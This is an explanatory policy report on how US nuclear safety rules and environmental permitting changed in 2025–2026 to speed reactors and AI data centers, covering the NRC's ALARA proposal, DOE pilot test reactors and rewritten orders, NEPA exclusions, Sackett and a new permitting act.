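The NRC uses a risk of about 5% per sievert, or 1,000 millisieverts. Someone who receives one sievert over many years therefore has about a one-in-twenty chance of dying of a cancer that the radiation caused. Under LNT, the risk from smaller doses is proportional:

- A person who receives 1 millisievert a year for 20 years gets 0.02 sieverts in total. The added risk is 0.02 × 5%, or 0.1%.
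- A worker who receives the limit of 50 millisieverts every year for 20 years gets 1 sievert. The added risk is 5%.

About 20% of Americans die of cancer anyway, so the total risk would be about 20.1% for the first person and 25% for the second.

Real workers are much closer to the first case. In the NRC's annual exposure reports, the average measurable dose for reactor workers has been roughly 1 millisievert a year. Among 10,000 people who work for 20 years at that dose, LNT predicts about 10 extra cancer deaths. With the legal limit unchanged, it would predict 50 if the average rose to 5 millisieverts and 500 if everyone worked at the limit, which nobody expects.

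The lowest of these predictions is the least certain, and the true number could be zero, because researchers can't easily detect such a small effect against the ordinary cancer rate. But two large studies of radiation workers have so far found that the risk of some cancers rises in proportion to total dose, even at low doses. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, told the American Nuclear Society that the NRC didn't acknowledge key studies supporting LNT in its proposal. The highest prediction depends much less on the dispute about small doses, because a worker who spent 20 years at the limit would accumulate ten times the dose below which Guerra and Khlaaf call the evidence weak.

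The NRC's claim that the limits are far below the levels associated with known health effects is therefore a little misleading. It may be fair for a single year at the limit, but not for a career. Other agencies are stricter about workplace risks. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration considers one death per 1,000 workers a significant risk, according to Scientific American. By the LNT calculation, 20 years at today's average dose already reaches that level.

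People who live near nuclear facilities receive far less. The EPA once studied air emissions from 412 facilities licensed by the NRC or the states. Most exposed nobody to more than 0.01 millisieverts a year, and none exceeded the current standard of 0.1. An average American receives about 6.2 millisieverts a year from all sources, including medical scans. Raising the emissions standard to 0.25 would increase the calculated risk of fatal cancer from about 0.04% to 0.09% for someone who received the maximum allowed dose for 70 years. Since none of the facilities the EPA studied needed a higher standard, the change would probably help new reactors more than old ones.

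### Whether doses would rise

The effect on health depends mostly on what operators do once ALARA is gone. The NRC expects doses to stay far below the limits. Work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive because operators have to restrict access and survey them more often. Doug True of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, told McDermott that plants would not "throw open the doors and let everything run up to the limits."

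The NRC's own proposal gives some support to Lyman's prediction that doses would rise. According to the proposal, workers rarely receive even small fractions of the limit because of operators' dose management practices, which generally follow ALARA. Bahadori has a similar worry about doses to the public. He told Scientific American that current levels are well below the proposed 0.25 millisieverts, but that he wasn't sure they would stay there without pressure from the regulator.

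Nieh defended the change with a comparison to driving. If the speed limit is 55 miles per hour, he said, a second rule to drive "as slow as reasonably achievable" would leave drivers guessing. The comparison supports him less than it seems to, because many states have a similar rule against driving faster than is reasonable for the conditions, even below the posted limit, and drivers and police manage with both. A better argument for fixed thresholds is that an engineer has to decide how thick to make a concrete wall years before the plant opens, whereas a driver can slow down when it rains.

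Lyman would fix ALARA instead of removing it. He says it already lets operators weigh costs against benefits, and that people who think otherwise have misunderstood it. Katy Huff, a former assistant energy secretary for nuclear energy, had expected the NRC to define "reasonable" and leave the principle in place. The NRC considered issuing a clarification but decided this wouldn't be a lasting solution. It doesn't seem to have tried hard to show why. It could have put the same price per person-rem into a rule that kept the ALARA duty, which would have given designers a number while leaving operators responsible for small doses.

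The dose limit for workers is another problem. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, which most countries follow, recommends that workers receive an average of no more than 20 millisieverts a year. The NRC kept its limit at 50, partly because actual doses were already below the international figure, and ALARA helped keep them there. Higley told McDermott that if the United States drops ALARA, it may need to adopt the international limit. The logic seems right to me, because a high limit is easier to defend when another rule keeps doses well below it. The July proposal does not address this point well.

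The NRC estimates that the whole proposal would save the industry about $9.5 million a year. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham who supports dropping ALARA, told Scientific American that savings this small could not be what stops companies from building reactors. A single plant can cost more than $30 billion. The low estimate also suggests that the NRC expects operators to change little. If designers of new reactors save much more, for example by leaving out shielding, which is hard to add later, workers at those plants will probably receive higher doses.

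The NRC took comments on the proposal until August 31. It planned to publish the final rule on February 17, 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). On that schedule, ALARA would still be a legal duty at NRC-licensed plants in December 2026. The Energy Department has already dropped ALARA for its own reactors without a public rulemaking, according to Zhang's *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (2026).

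### Licensing rules and review times

Some of the licensing reforms began long before Trump's order. The most important is Part 53, a new set of rules for advanced reactors. The older rules were developed around large water-cooled reactors, so a company with a gas-cooled or salt-cooled design often had to ask for exemptions from requirements that made no sense for it. Part 53 lets companies use risk analysis to show how their own design meets the safety requirements. In 2019, Congress ordered the NRC to write the new rules by the end of 2027. The agency finished in March 2026, more than a year early, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). Trump's order may have sped up the last stage.

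The table separates Part 53 from the main changes the NRC made in response to the order. The planned dates come from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's September timeline.

| Change | Origin | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Part 53 | 2019 law | Final, March 2026 |
| Mandatory hearings | 2025 order | In effect since May 15, 2026 |
| Contested hearings | 2025 order | Proposed in March 2026; final rule planned for October |
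| Use of test data from other departments | 2025 order | Final, October 22, 2026 |
| Radiation protection | 2025 order | Proposed in July 2026; final rule planned for February 2027 |
| Reactor licensing, oversight and siting | 2025 order | Proposed in July 2026; final rule planned for February 2027 |

The Atomic Energy Act has long required a hearing before the NRC permits a reactor's construction, even if nobody objects. In these mandatory hearings, the commission checks whether its staff reviewed the application properly. The new rule gives the commission more flexibility in how it holds them, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance lists no public comment period for the change. Neighbors probably lose little from a simpler hearing when nobody has objected to the reactor.

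Residents have more at stake in contested hearings, where someone challenges a particular part of an application. At the imagined campus, a resident who thought the evacuation plan ignored a new school could object there. Shorter deadlines would favor the company, which already has its experts and documents, over a resident who has to find both.

The October rule lets companies support their applications with analyses and test data from reactors that the Energy Department or the military has approved (Patel, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*). Companies still have to show that they meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences from the approved reactor in design, site or hazards, according to Fletcher (2026), in *How The U.S. Is Removing Regulatory Hurdles To Increase Nuclear Power*. Reusing good data is sensible, but how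 much protection the rule preserves will depend on how closely NRC staff examine the Energy Department's or the military's work.

Other proposals are harder to classify as procedural. One from September 2026 would reduce reporting of non-emergency events, allow more flexible control room staffing and change the requirements for earthquake risk, according to Martucci. Reports of minor events can help a regulator learn of a problem before it becomes serious. Small reactors with simple controls may well need fewer operators, but that depends on the design.

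The volume of proposals also makes them harder for outsiders to check. On July 20, 2026, at least six were open for comment, including the radiation proposal and the overhaul of reactor licensing. Comments on those two closed on the same day. The NRC called the licensing changes the most significant in years, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). A watchdog group with one or two nuclear specialists cannot assign a lawyer to each proposal as a company can.

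Reviews, which Fletcher reports could once take five years, have become faster. In 2026 the NRC approved construction of the country's first small modular reactor, a 300-megawatt unit that the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, plans to build at Oak Ridge. TVA had applied in May 2025, so the review took less than 18 months. The NRC (2026) also issued a construction permit for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor, its third permit for an advanced reactor that year.

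These permits don't yet show that the NRC can meet Trump's deadline for a complete license. A construction permit lets a company build a reactor, but operating it requires a separate license. TVA also had a head start, because the NRC had approved its site for small reactors in 2019. And the NRC had done fast reviews before the order. In November 2024 it approved construction of Hermes 2, a small demonstration plant in Tennessee, about 16 months after Kairos Power applied. The NRC had recently reviewed a very similar design.

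The recent permits show that the NRC can work quickly with ALARA still in its regulations, which weakens the argument that the agency has to loosen its radiation rules to license reactors faster. But they support the reformers on another point, since better management and experience with a design seem to have saved a lot of time without any change to the dose limits.

### The commission's independence

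Trump has weakened the independence that Congress gave the NRC in the 1970s. His February 2025 order puts the agency's rulemaking under White House oversight and bars staff at independent agencies from adopting an interpretation of the law that contradicts the president's or the attorney general's.

In June 2025, President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman of the NRC. The law that created the agency allows a president to remove commissioners for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Hanson said Trump had removed him without cause.

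Supporters of the changes can answer that voters elect the president but not the commissioners. They can add that if Congress and the president both want more reactors, it is undemocratic for an agency to keep stalling those reactors. This is a reasonable argument about how much risk the country should accept but a much weaker one about whether a particular valve will work, and the same commissioners decide both.

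The radiation proposal is some evidence that the NRC can still resist pressure. The agency kept LNT after the president had called the model unscientific. It also declined to raise the dose limit for the general public. The Energy Department's Idaho National Laboratory had recommended raising it, partly to make the public more accepting of radiation. But on ALARA, the agency reversed a position it had defended five years earlier, citing the president's order as its opportunity to do so. It based the reversal on a different judgment about how the rule works in practice and offered little new science.

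Outsiders can read and dispute the NRC's reasons for that judgment, but they can't as easily tell what the White House changed during its review or whether commissioners would have voted differently if Hanson had kept his job. The same uncertainty will apply to individual licenses, because a commissioner who wants more time to examine a design now has to consider the 18-month deadline and the risk of dismissal.

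## Test reactors approved by the Department of Energy

A company can avoid the NRC, at least for its first reactor, if the Department of Energy approves the reactor instead. The department has regulated its own reactors since the 1970s, but until recently these were a handful on government property. In May 2025, Executive Order 14301, published as *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (Federal Register, 2025), opened this route to private companies. It required the energy secretary to approve at least three reactors in a new pilot program, with the goal of bringing each to criticality, the point at which a reactor sustains a chain reaction, by July 4, 2026.

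That left a little over 13 months to choose the companies, review their designs and get the reactors built. Katy Huff, who ran the department's nuclear energy office until 2024, said that research reactors typically take at least two years from the start of construction (Brumfiel, 2026, *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*, NPR).

### How authorization differs from a license

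Congress gave the NRC authority over reactors that demonstrate whether a design is suitable for commercial use. Trump's order gets around this by finding that an advanced reactor is for research if the Department of Energy controls it and it produces no commercial electricity. Lyman (2026), in *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives*, calls the arrangement "legally dubious." He has a point, because some of the companies openly describe their tests as steps toward a product. One of them, Aalo Atomics, said its test had validated its systems "at commercial scale," according to Nuclear News' *Aalo Atomics achieves criticality on July 4* (2026). Defenders can answer that every commercial design starts as an experiment and that nobody yet knows how well these designs work.

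The Department of Energy reviews applications under a contract and its own internal orders, without the hearing that neighbors can request at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Its authorization standard for the program (Department of Energy, 2025) lets applicants "negotiate" with the department and aims for safety and security with "the minimum requirements necessary."

Each applicant also gets a "Concierge Team" of officials who help speed up its application and report directly to the energy secretary. For reactors on federal land, the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Safety Policy for Onsite Nuclear Facilities* gives the secretary's representatives on that team the final say over removing obstacles in the process. Staff have 14 days to decide on an exemption request, and the secretary personally approves the startup of new reactors.

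If a reviewer wants another month of tests on a shutdown system, the company can complain to a team whose job is to keep the application moving. That team answers to Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who will approve the startup and who publicly promised in February 2026 that "multiple" reactors would be critical before July 4. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 to avoid conflicts like this. The reviewers included about a dozen experts on loan from the NRC and around 30 from the department, so the program had people who could find flaws. It's harder to know how free they felt to delay a reactor because of one.

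### The rewritten orders

The department's internal orders cover almost everything at its reactors, from safety systems to guards. Brumfiel obtained more than a dozen orders that officials had rewritten for the program over the previous months. The officials had cut more than 750 pages, about two thirds of the total, and shared the new versions with the companies but not the public. This was legal, but the department had normally posted its orders in a public database.

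The department replied that it had shared early copies as part of an "iterative effort" to speed up reviews while maintaining safety and security. The copies Brumfiel saw had "Approved" on their covers and no sign that they were drafts. In late February, the department responded to a freedom of information request by telling NPR that the orders were now on a public website, according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026). By the time outsiders could read the rules, the companies had worked under them for months, and two, Antares Nuclear and Radiant Industries, had announced that they had completed their preliminary safety analyses.

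The wording of the rules is better evidence of whether protection fell than their page count, because a long rule can be shortened just by cutting repetition. The table compares the old and new versions, drawing on the Department of Energy's *Radiation Protection of the Public and the Environment* (2011), its 2025 replacement of the same name, Brumfiel's reporting on security and NPR's on accident investigations.

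| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Groundwater | "Must be protected"; monitoring required | "Consideration must be given" to avoiding or minimizing contamination; monitoring optional |
| Radioactive liquid in public sewers | Prohibited unless it meets eight conditions, including annual caps | "Should be avoided" unless it meets three conditions; no annual caps |
| Dose to the public | 1 millisievert a year, and ALARA below that | 1 millisievert a year |
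| Dose from land or equipment released for other uses | 0.25 millisieverts a year for land, 0.01 for equipment | The general limit of 1 millisievert |
| Worker dose that can trigger a federal accident investigation | Twice the legal limit | Four times the legal limit |
| Security | Seven orders, over 500 pages | One order, 23 pages |

The main limits on dose didn't change. The limit for workers is in a federal regulation, which the department can't rewrite without public notice, and federal standards for radioactive air emissions still apply. But the department's new order loosened or removed several other limits. The old order capped most radioactive material going into a public sewer at 1 curie a year, with separate caps for tritium and carbon-14, and the new one sets no such limit. The ceiling on doses from used equipment that a company sells is now a hundred times higher, though actual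 doses may stay low because the company still needs approval for any contamination left on the equipment.

The new requirements are stricter in one respect. They omit an option in the old order that let officials approve temporary public doses of up to 5 millisieverts in a year. The department also set a goal that the worst accident a new reactor is designed to withstand should expose someone at the site boundary to no more than 50 millisieverts, a fifth of its existing guideline. Meeting that goal would better protect people living nearby, but the policy describes it as an "aiming point" and not a requirement.

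The department began removing ALARA, the duty to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, before it announced the change. Brumfiel found that officials had started taking it out of the orders by August 2025. Wright approved ending it in a January 2026 memo, citing the scientific evidence and the burden on nuclear energy. The old order had applied ALARA to the design and operation of facilities. Tison Campbell, a former NRC lawyer, told Brumfiel that without it companies could use less concrete shielding and have people work longer shifts, which would save money but could raise workers' doses. The NRC wants to make a similar change, but it published its reasons and took comments first.

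Under the old order, an accident dose of 100 millisieverts, twice the annual limit for workers, met the criterion for a formal investigation, according to NPR. The criterion is now 200 millisieverts. Officials could still investigate if a worker received 150 millisieverts, three times the annual limit, but the dose alone would no longer meet the criterion.

On security, the Department of Energy's *Office of Nuclear Energy Safeguards and Security* (2025) dropped detailed requirements on firearms training, emergency drills and guards' working hours. Companies now plan their defenses around a local assessment of the threat. If the responsible official doesn't object in writing to a security plan within five business days, the plan counts as approved. Some of the old requirements probably made little sense for a small, remote reactor, since the department had written them for sites that include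 nuclear weapons facilities. The five-day rule is harder to defend, because if the several offices that are supposed to review a plan are busy that week, it can take effect without anyone approving it. Lyman told Brumfiel that companies could "write their own ticket" on security, and he worries about theft because several designs use uranium that is more highly enriched than the fuel in ordinary plants.

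### Whether the changes made the rules better

The department argues that the old rules were cumbersome and that its new ones keep the same standard of safety with less paperwork. Some critics partly agree. Huff agrees that ALARA is worth reconsidering because regulators and companies have often applied it too strictly, but she called the changes "very clearly a loosening" that the public should have been able to discuss. The health physicist Emily Caffrey told Brumfiel that ALARA had cost the industry money but that she didn't think it had been "incredibly problematic." She also objected to the environmental changes, saying that replacing "must" with "should" is a big change in meaning. She couldn't see why anyone would drop the requirement to use the best available technology to keep radioactive discharges out of water.

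The new orders also eliminate the job of cognizant system engineer, who is responsible for understanding one critical safety system. A small reactor may have few such systems, and one engineer might cover them all. Still, eliminating the job is odd when nobody has operated these designs before.

Christopher Hanson, the NRC chairman whom Trump fired, doubted that shorter orders would speed up reviews, because contractors had known exactly how to comply with the detailed ones. Campbell thought the new wording might get companies into trouble. A discharge into a sewer could comply with the department's order but still violate the Clean Water Act, which the order cannot change.

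Nieh's best argument for removing ALARA at the NRC is that engineers need definite numbers instead of an open-ended duty. Anyone persuaded by it should dislike much of the Energy Department's rewrite, which often made definite requirements vaguer. The department replaced a cap of 1 curie with a general instruction to avoid discharges, and a list of required groundwater measures with things that operators "may" do. The department's replies published by NPR are general and don't explain why it removed particular protections.

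Besides rewriting its orders, the department proposed in January 2026 to drop some worker safety standards on respiratory protection and welding. It had to publish this proposal because the change involves a regulation.

### The exemption from environmental review

Trump also told the energy secretary to "eliminate or expedite" environmental reviews. On February 2, 2026, the department created a categorical exclusion for advanced reactors, effective the same day. It covers siting, building, operating and decommissioning the reactors, according to Nuclear News' *DOE announces NEPA exclusion for advanced reactors* (2026).

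Before granting the exemption, the department has to decide that the reactor's fuel, design, operating plans and stock of radioactive material limit the risk to people off the site, and that the company can manage its waste. It also has to check for unusual circumstances, such as a site where even a small release could do significant damage. These conditions are sensible, and a tiny test reactor could easily meet them. But the department itself decides whether they are met, and it can choose whether to consult states, tribes and local governments. It has also said that the exemption is suitable for reactors that produce power, so it could cover much larger quantities of radioactive material than the first tests involved.

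### Four reactors by July 4

Four reactors reached criticality by the deadline, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department Continues to Deliver on President Trump’s Directive* (2026):

- Antares Nuclear's Mark-0, at Idaho National Laboratory, on June 4.
- Valar Atomics' Ward 250, at a state-backed energy lab in Utah, which the department announced on June 18.
- Deployable Energy's Unity, at Idaho National Laboratory, on June 30.
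- Aalo Atomics' test reactor, at Idaho National Laboratory, on July 4, twenty minutes after midnight.

The department beat a target that many people in the field thought unrealistic, and Aalo said it had gone from breaking ground to a chain reaction in eight months. The total slightly overstates the pilot program's success because it includes Deployable Energy, which was in a separate program. Three of the pilot's original 11 projects met the deadline. Trump's order had described the pilot as a way to build reactors outside the national laboratories, but only Valar's was away from one.

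The department credits its new authorization process. Faster approval must have helped, but so did small designs, eager investors and a much easier goal than making electricity. At least three of the four tests were at zero power, meaning the chain reaction sustained itself but produced almost no heat.

Engineers can use such a test to check their calculations of how neutrons behave in the core and to see whether the controls start and stop the reaction as expected. They learn much less about cooling, and some of the worst accidents began with cooling failures. At Three Mile Island and Fukushima, the chain reaction had already stopped when the fuel melted. The radioactive material that builds up in the fuel keeps giving off heat after a shutdown, and operators couldn't remove that heat fast enough.

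Aalo plans a reactor that generates 10 megawatts of electricity, which would require roughly 30 megawatts of heat. Immediately after a shutdown from full power, the core would still produce about 6% of that heat, or nearly 2 megawatts, which the cooling system would have to remove. If the same core had run at 100 watts, the leftover heat would be at most about 6 watts. A short test at zero power also can't show whether hot coolant will corrode the pipes or how the fuel will hold up after a year of heat and radiation.

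The Department of Energy overstated the result when it said that Antares's test "confirmed the reactor would be able to operate safely," because the test confirmed only one of the things that safe operation requires. But the critics' warnings are also weaker for these particular tests, which ran at zero power. With so little radioactive material in the core, even a badly run test would have been unlikely to harm people nearby. Workers could have been in more danger. In 1961, a sudden surge of power at a small Army reactor in Idaho killed three men who were working on it while it was shut down.

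### What has happened since July

Patel (2026), in *Oklo’s Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality*, reported on August 6 that Oklo's Groves reactor in Texas had become the fifth in the pilot to reach criticality, and the first on private land. It had missed the deadline by about a month. Deep Fission, another company in the pilot, had only just received approval of the safety design for its underground reactor at that point, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026). Radiant had said in February that it was on track for a summer startup, but its reactor was not among the first five. The delays might mean that reviewers insisted on better answers, or only that parts and fuel arrived late.

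The published accounts of the startups mention no accidents, but this is weak evidence about the new orders because the reactors have done so little. Outsiders also depend on the department for information about problems. Under the Department of Energy's *Accident Investigations* (2025), the assistant secretary for nuclear energy, whose office authorizes the reactors, decides whether to appoint an investigation board. The board must be independent of the managers responsible for the facility, and the department has to publish its report. But a leak or a high dose that doesn't lead to a board might never become public in the same detail.

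The harder tests are still to come. By late October, Antares had moved on to the department's review of Mark-1, a reactor that will produce electricity (Patel, 2026, *Antares Secures BWXT Fuel Agreement, Advances DOE Review for Electricity-Producing Mark-1*). Aalo plans to have a 10-megawatt reactor powering a data center at its Idaho site in 2027.

### From test reactors to data centers

Among the first five reactors, Aalo's has the clearest connection to AI. Aalo wants to combine several of them into a 50-megawatt plant designed for AI data centers. The imagined 500-megawatt campus would need ten such plants, not counting spares. Oklo's Groves, by contrast, is a reactor for testing isotope production. The Pentagon, which flew Valar's prototype to Utah without its fuel, is interested in small reactors for military bases.

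The department's rewritten rules cover both test reactors and reactors that it authorizes under Trump's national security order, including those meant to power AI data centers on its land. In July 2025 the department chose four of its sites for AI data centers, including Idaho and Oak Ridge. Executive Order 14301 would not by itself let a company sell electricity without NRC approval, because its research finding covers only reactors that produce no commercial power. A reactor that powers its owner's on-site data center comes close to producing commercial power. If the data center sells computing to customers, it is hard to regard the electricity it uses as part of an experiment.

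Companies will still need NRC licenses for ordinary commercial plants, but the department's tests are supposed to make licensing faster. In October 2025 the two agencies updated an agreement to share expertise and coordinate their reviews, according to Nuclear News' *NRC, DOE update MOU* (2025). The NRC's October 2026 rule on reusing test data is also meant to speed up licensing. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that the NRC has agreed to "greatly restrict" its own review of facilities the department has authorized. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, however, warns that the NRC may raise concerns again for later reactors even after the department has resolved them.

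From a safety point of view, companies should welcome having to answer the same question for both the department and the NRC. Measurements from a reactor that has run hot for a year would be better evidence than any computer model, and it would be wasteful for the NRC to ignore them. The NRC has more reason to re-examine the department's judgments about what is safe enough. Suppose the department accepts thinner shielding on a test reactor because its orders no longer include ALARA. The reactor runs for a few months, nobody exceeds a dose limit, and the company then applies to the NRC to build fifty more. If NRC staff look only at what differs between the test reactor and the commercial one, they won't examine the shielding, because it is the same.

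## Environmental review and permits for data centers

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for AI data centers. Most of the changes that now help data centers apply equally to highways and gas pipelines, even though the order looks like the clearest case of urgency about AI loosening environmental rules. If the government would have made those changes without AI, critics who blame AI are wrong about the cause, even if they are right that environmental protection has weakened.

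The table marks a step as specific to AI if it covers only AI data centers and the things they depend on.

| Date | Step | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Supreme Court narrows the Clean Water Act | General |
| January 2025 | Executive Order 14141 on AI infrastructure | AI |
| February 2025 | White House withdraws its NEPA regulations | General |
| May 2025 | Supreme Court narrows NEPA reviews | General |
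| July 2025 | Executive Order 14318 on data center permits | AI |
| December 2026 | Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | General, with clauses on data centers' costs |

### The first steps in 2025

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. It directed the Defense and Energy Departments to find federal land where companies could build very large AI data centers, and it told agencies to speed up the permits. In return, developers had to pay to build the data centers and supply enough new clean power to run them. Support for faster AI permits therefore extends beyond Trump and his party. He and Biden differed more over what to ask of the companies in exchange.

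In February 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, withdrew its regulations on how every federal agency must carry out a NEPA review, which dated from 1978. The withdrawal had little to do with AI. Trump had asked for it on his first day back in office, in an order about energy production, and a federal appeals court had said in November 2024 that the council never had the power to issue binding rules. Agencies still had to follow the statute, but each could now write its own procedures, and several made public comment on draft studies optional.

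In May 2025 the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a proposed railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. A lower court had faulted the environmental study for neglecting the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court held that the agency didn't have to study those effects. The environmental lawyer Bookbinder (2026) explains in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* that the Court also told judges to give agencies "substantial deference" on what a study covers and how well it describes the effects. All eight justices who took part agreed on the result, including the three appointed by Democratic presidents.

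The ruling matters for data centers even though the case was about oil. Suppose the imagined 500-megawatt campus needs a federal permit, and a power company plans to expand a gas plant 50 miles away to help supply it. After *Seven County*, the agency issuing the permit can probably leave the plant's exhaust out of its environmental review, because the plant is a separate project in a different place.

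### What Executive Order 14318 offers

Trump revoked Biden's order on July 23, 2025, and replaced it with Executive Order 14318, published as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The White House explicitly gave AI as the reason. In its AI Action Plan, released with the order, it complained that environmental permitting made it "almost impossible" to build data centers and their power supply fast enough, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order to Facilitate Data Center Development*.

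The order helps "qualifying projects." A project qualifies if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, it adds more than 100 megawatts of electric load, it protects national security, or one of four cabinet secretaries designates it. A data center must need more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI work to meet the order's definition of a data center project, although news reports often describe the spending and load tests as alternatives. A $600 million data center that needs 60 megawatts doesn't meet the definition. The $500 million test matters for the other things the order covers, such as transmission lines, gas pipelines, power plants and chip factories. The order omits Biden's condition about clean power, and its list of favored generators includes gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment but not wind or solar.

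A qualifying project can benefit from these shortcuts:

- **Categorical exclusions.** Agencies had ten days to list existing exclusions that might help, and the Council on Environmental Quality had to work with them on new ones.
- **Federal money without a review.** If loans, grants or tax incentives cover less than half of a project's cost, agencies presume that the money doesn't trigger NEPA.
- **A public timetable.** Officials can add the project to FAST-41, a 2015 program that posts the schedule of a project's federal reviews online and coordinates the agencies involved.
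- **Easier pollution rules.** The EPA has to develop or modify regulations on air, water, toxic substances and contaminated land that affect these projects.
- **Contaminated sites.** The EPA also has to identify polluted land that developers could reuse and issue guidance to speed up the reviews.
- **One study of endangered species.** Wildlife agencies can assess ten years of common construction work at selected federal sites together, instead of project by project.
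- **A wetlands permit.** The Army Corps of Engineers had 180 days to decide whether data centers need a nationwide permit of their own.
- **Federal land.** The Interior, Energy and Defense Departments can offer sites.

The order also told the Commerce Department to set up financial support, which makes the rule about federal money more important. If a $2 billion gas plant for the campus received an $800 million federal loan, the loan would cover 40% of the cost and, under the presumption, would not by itself require an environmental study. An official could still decide that the government had enough control over the project to require one.

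Few of these shortcuts had an immediate effect. Beveridge & Diamond, a law firm that advises data center developers, warned that many of them would require agencies to change regulations first, which is slow and can lead to lawsuits. Of the shortcuts, projects have most visibly used federal land, but the Energy Department was already choosing sites before Trump signed the order. The department's February 2026 exclusion for advanced reactors could also help data centers, though it came from the order on reactor testing. The EPA linked its 2026 guidance on islanded gas plants to the president's data center agenda, so the order's influence is probably easiest to trace in air rules.

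A nationwide permit from the Army Corps of Engineers already covered some data centers, but the developer had to notify the Corps before construction and could destroy no more than half an acre of wetland. The administration's AI Action Plan favored a permit without either restriction. When the Corps renewed its nationwide permits in January 2026, it instead added data centers to the existing permit's examples of commercial development and kept the half-acre limit.

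### How a ruling about a house lot helped data centers

The largest change in wetlands permits came from *Sackett v. EPA* (2023), in which the Supreme Court limited the Clean Water Act to wetlands with a continuous surface connection to a relatively permanent body of water, such as a river or lake. A marsh generally has no federal protection if it drains into a river underground or if a road separates it from the river. The Court ruled for the Sacketts, a couple who wanted to build a house near an Idaho lake on a lot that the EPA said contained protected wetlands.

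Willson (2026), in *The ‘time-consuming’ permits dozens of data centers are skipping*, reported on a POLITICO analysis of 95 Corps documents and permit records from January 2024 to June 2026. The analysis found at least 26 data centers under construction in streams and wetlands with streamlined permits. Dozens more were being built without any wetlands permit in states such as Texas, Utah and West Virginia. In dry states, the act covers so few waters that some developers may never need to contact the Corps.

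The imagined campus shows how one ruling can remove several protections. Suppose only 0.4 of the six acres of wetland under its turbine yard have a surface connection to a stream. The other 5.6 acres no longer count toward the half-acre limit of the nationwide permit, so the project qualifies for it. The developer can then fill all six acres without an individual permit, and nobody has to study the site or ask the neighbors. If none of the wetland has a surface connection, the developer doesn't need a permit at all. There may then be no federal decision to review, in which case later changes to NEPA would make no difference.

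*Sackett* has probably done more to free data centers from federal review than anything done under Executive Order 14318 in its first year, though the case had nothing to do with AI. The dispute began in 2007, and home builders and farmers had wanted a narrower Clean Water Act for decades.

The contrast isn't perfect, because the Trump administration later narrowed the act's reach further. In 2025 the EPA told its regulators to read the ruling more strictly. The developers of a 600-acre site in Milam County, Texas, linked to the Stargate venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, then concluded that the wetlands there were no longer federally regulated and withdrew their permit request. The new reading applies to every kind of project, but the EPA's head had already named AI as one of the agency's five priorities. AI may have given officials another reason for the change, though this administration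 would probably have made it anyway.

### The permitting act of December 2026

President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on December 3, 2026, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). The Senate had passed it 62 to 33, with 15 Democrats in favor, and the House had passed it 249 to 176. The act changes NEPA, the Clean Water Act, the Endangered Species Act and the rules for building transmission lines, and these changes aren't limited to AI or data centers.

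The U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), as its sponsors offered it in November, begins by adding to NEPA the courts' earlier holding that the law doesn't require any particular outcome. Its changes to the rules for lawsuits go much further.

#### The time limit

Opponents now have 150 days to challenge a NEPA review in court. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) puts the old limit at up to six years. That was the general rule because NEPA set no deadline, so the six-year limit for suits against the federal government applied. But projects in the FAST-41 program already had a two-year limit, and highway projects have had a 150-day limit since 2012. Accounts that give a different old limit may be describing one of these exceptions.

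The new 150-day deadline for filing suit may be the least important of the changes. Bookbinder, who opposes the act, thinks that is "more than enough time" for anyone who took part in the review, and says that plaintiffs try to sue quickly. Plaintiffs also now start in a federal appeals court, where a one-page petition is enough to begin the case. The deadline will still hurt people who learn about a project late.

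#### Flawed reviews

A court that finds a serious flaw in a NEPA review can no longer cancel the project's approval and can only send the review back to the agency. The approval "shall remain in effect" while the agency makes corrections, according to the bill text that Bookbinder quotes. Judges also can't temporarily halt construction on NEPA grounds alone.

Suppose the Corps approves the campus's wetland fill after a study that omits flooding in a town downstream. Under the old rules, the town could ask a court to cancel the permit. If the court agreed, the developer would have to wait for a new study and might move the turbine yard to avoid losing in court again. Now construction can continue even if the town wins the same case. The wetland may be gone before the corrected study shows that it was holding back floodwater.

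Supporters of the act have good evidence that the old system was slow. In a study cited by Joule Post, the research group Resources for the Future looked at solar and wind projects that went through full environmental impact statements. Opponents sued over nearly a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects. Projects that faced a suit took 53 months to start operating, compared with 38 for the others, though some of that gap may be because people sue over the more difficult projects. The Breakthrough Institute found that agencies won 71% of appeals court cases over energy projects between 2013 and 2022, and that the litigation delayed the projects by an average of 3.9 years.

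Agencies won 71% of the cases and lost about 29%, so the lawsuits were not all frivolous. In some of the cases agencies lost, the court may have found only a small error. But the act's drawback is that it treats a study with a missing footnote the same as one that ignores the effects on a town.

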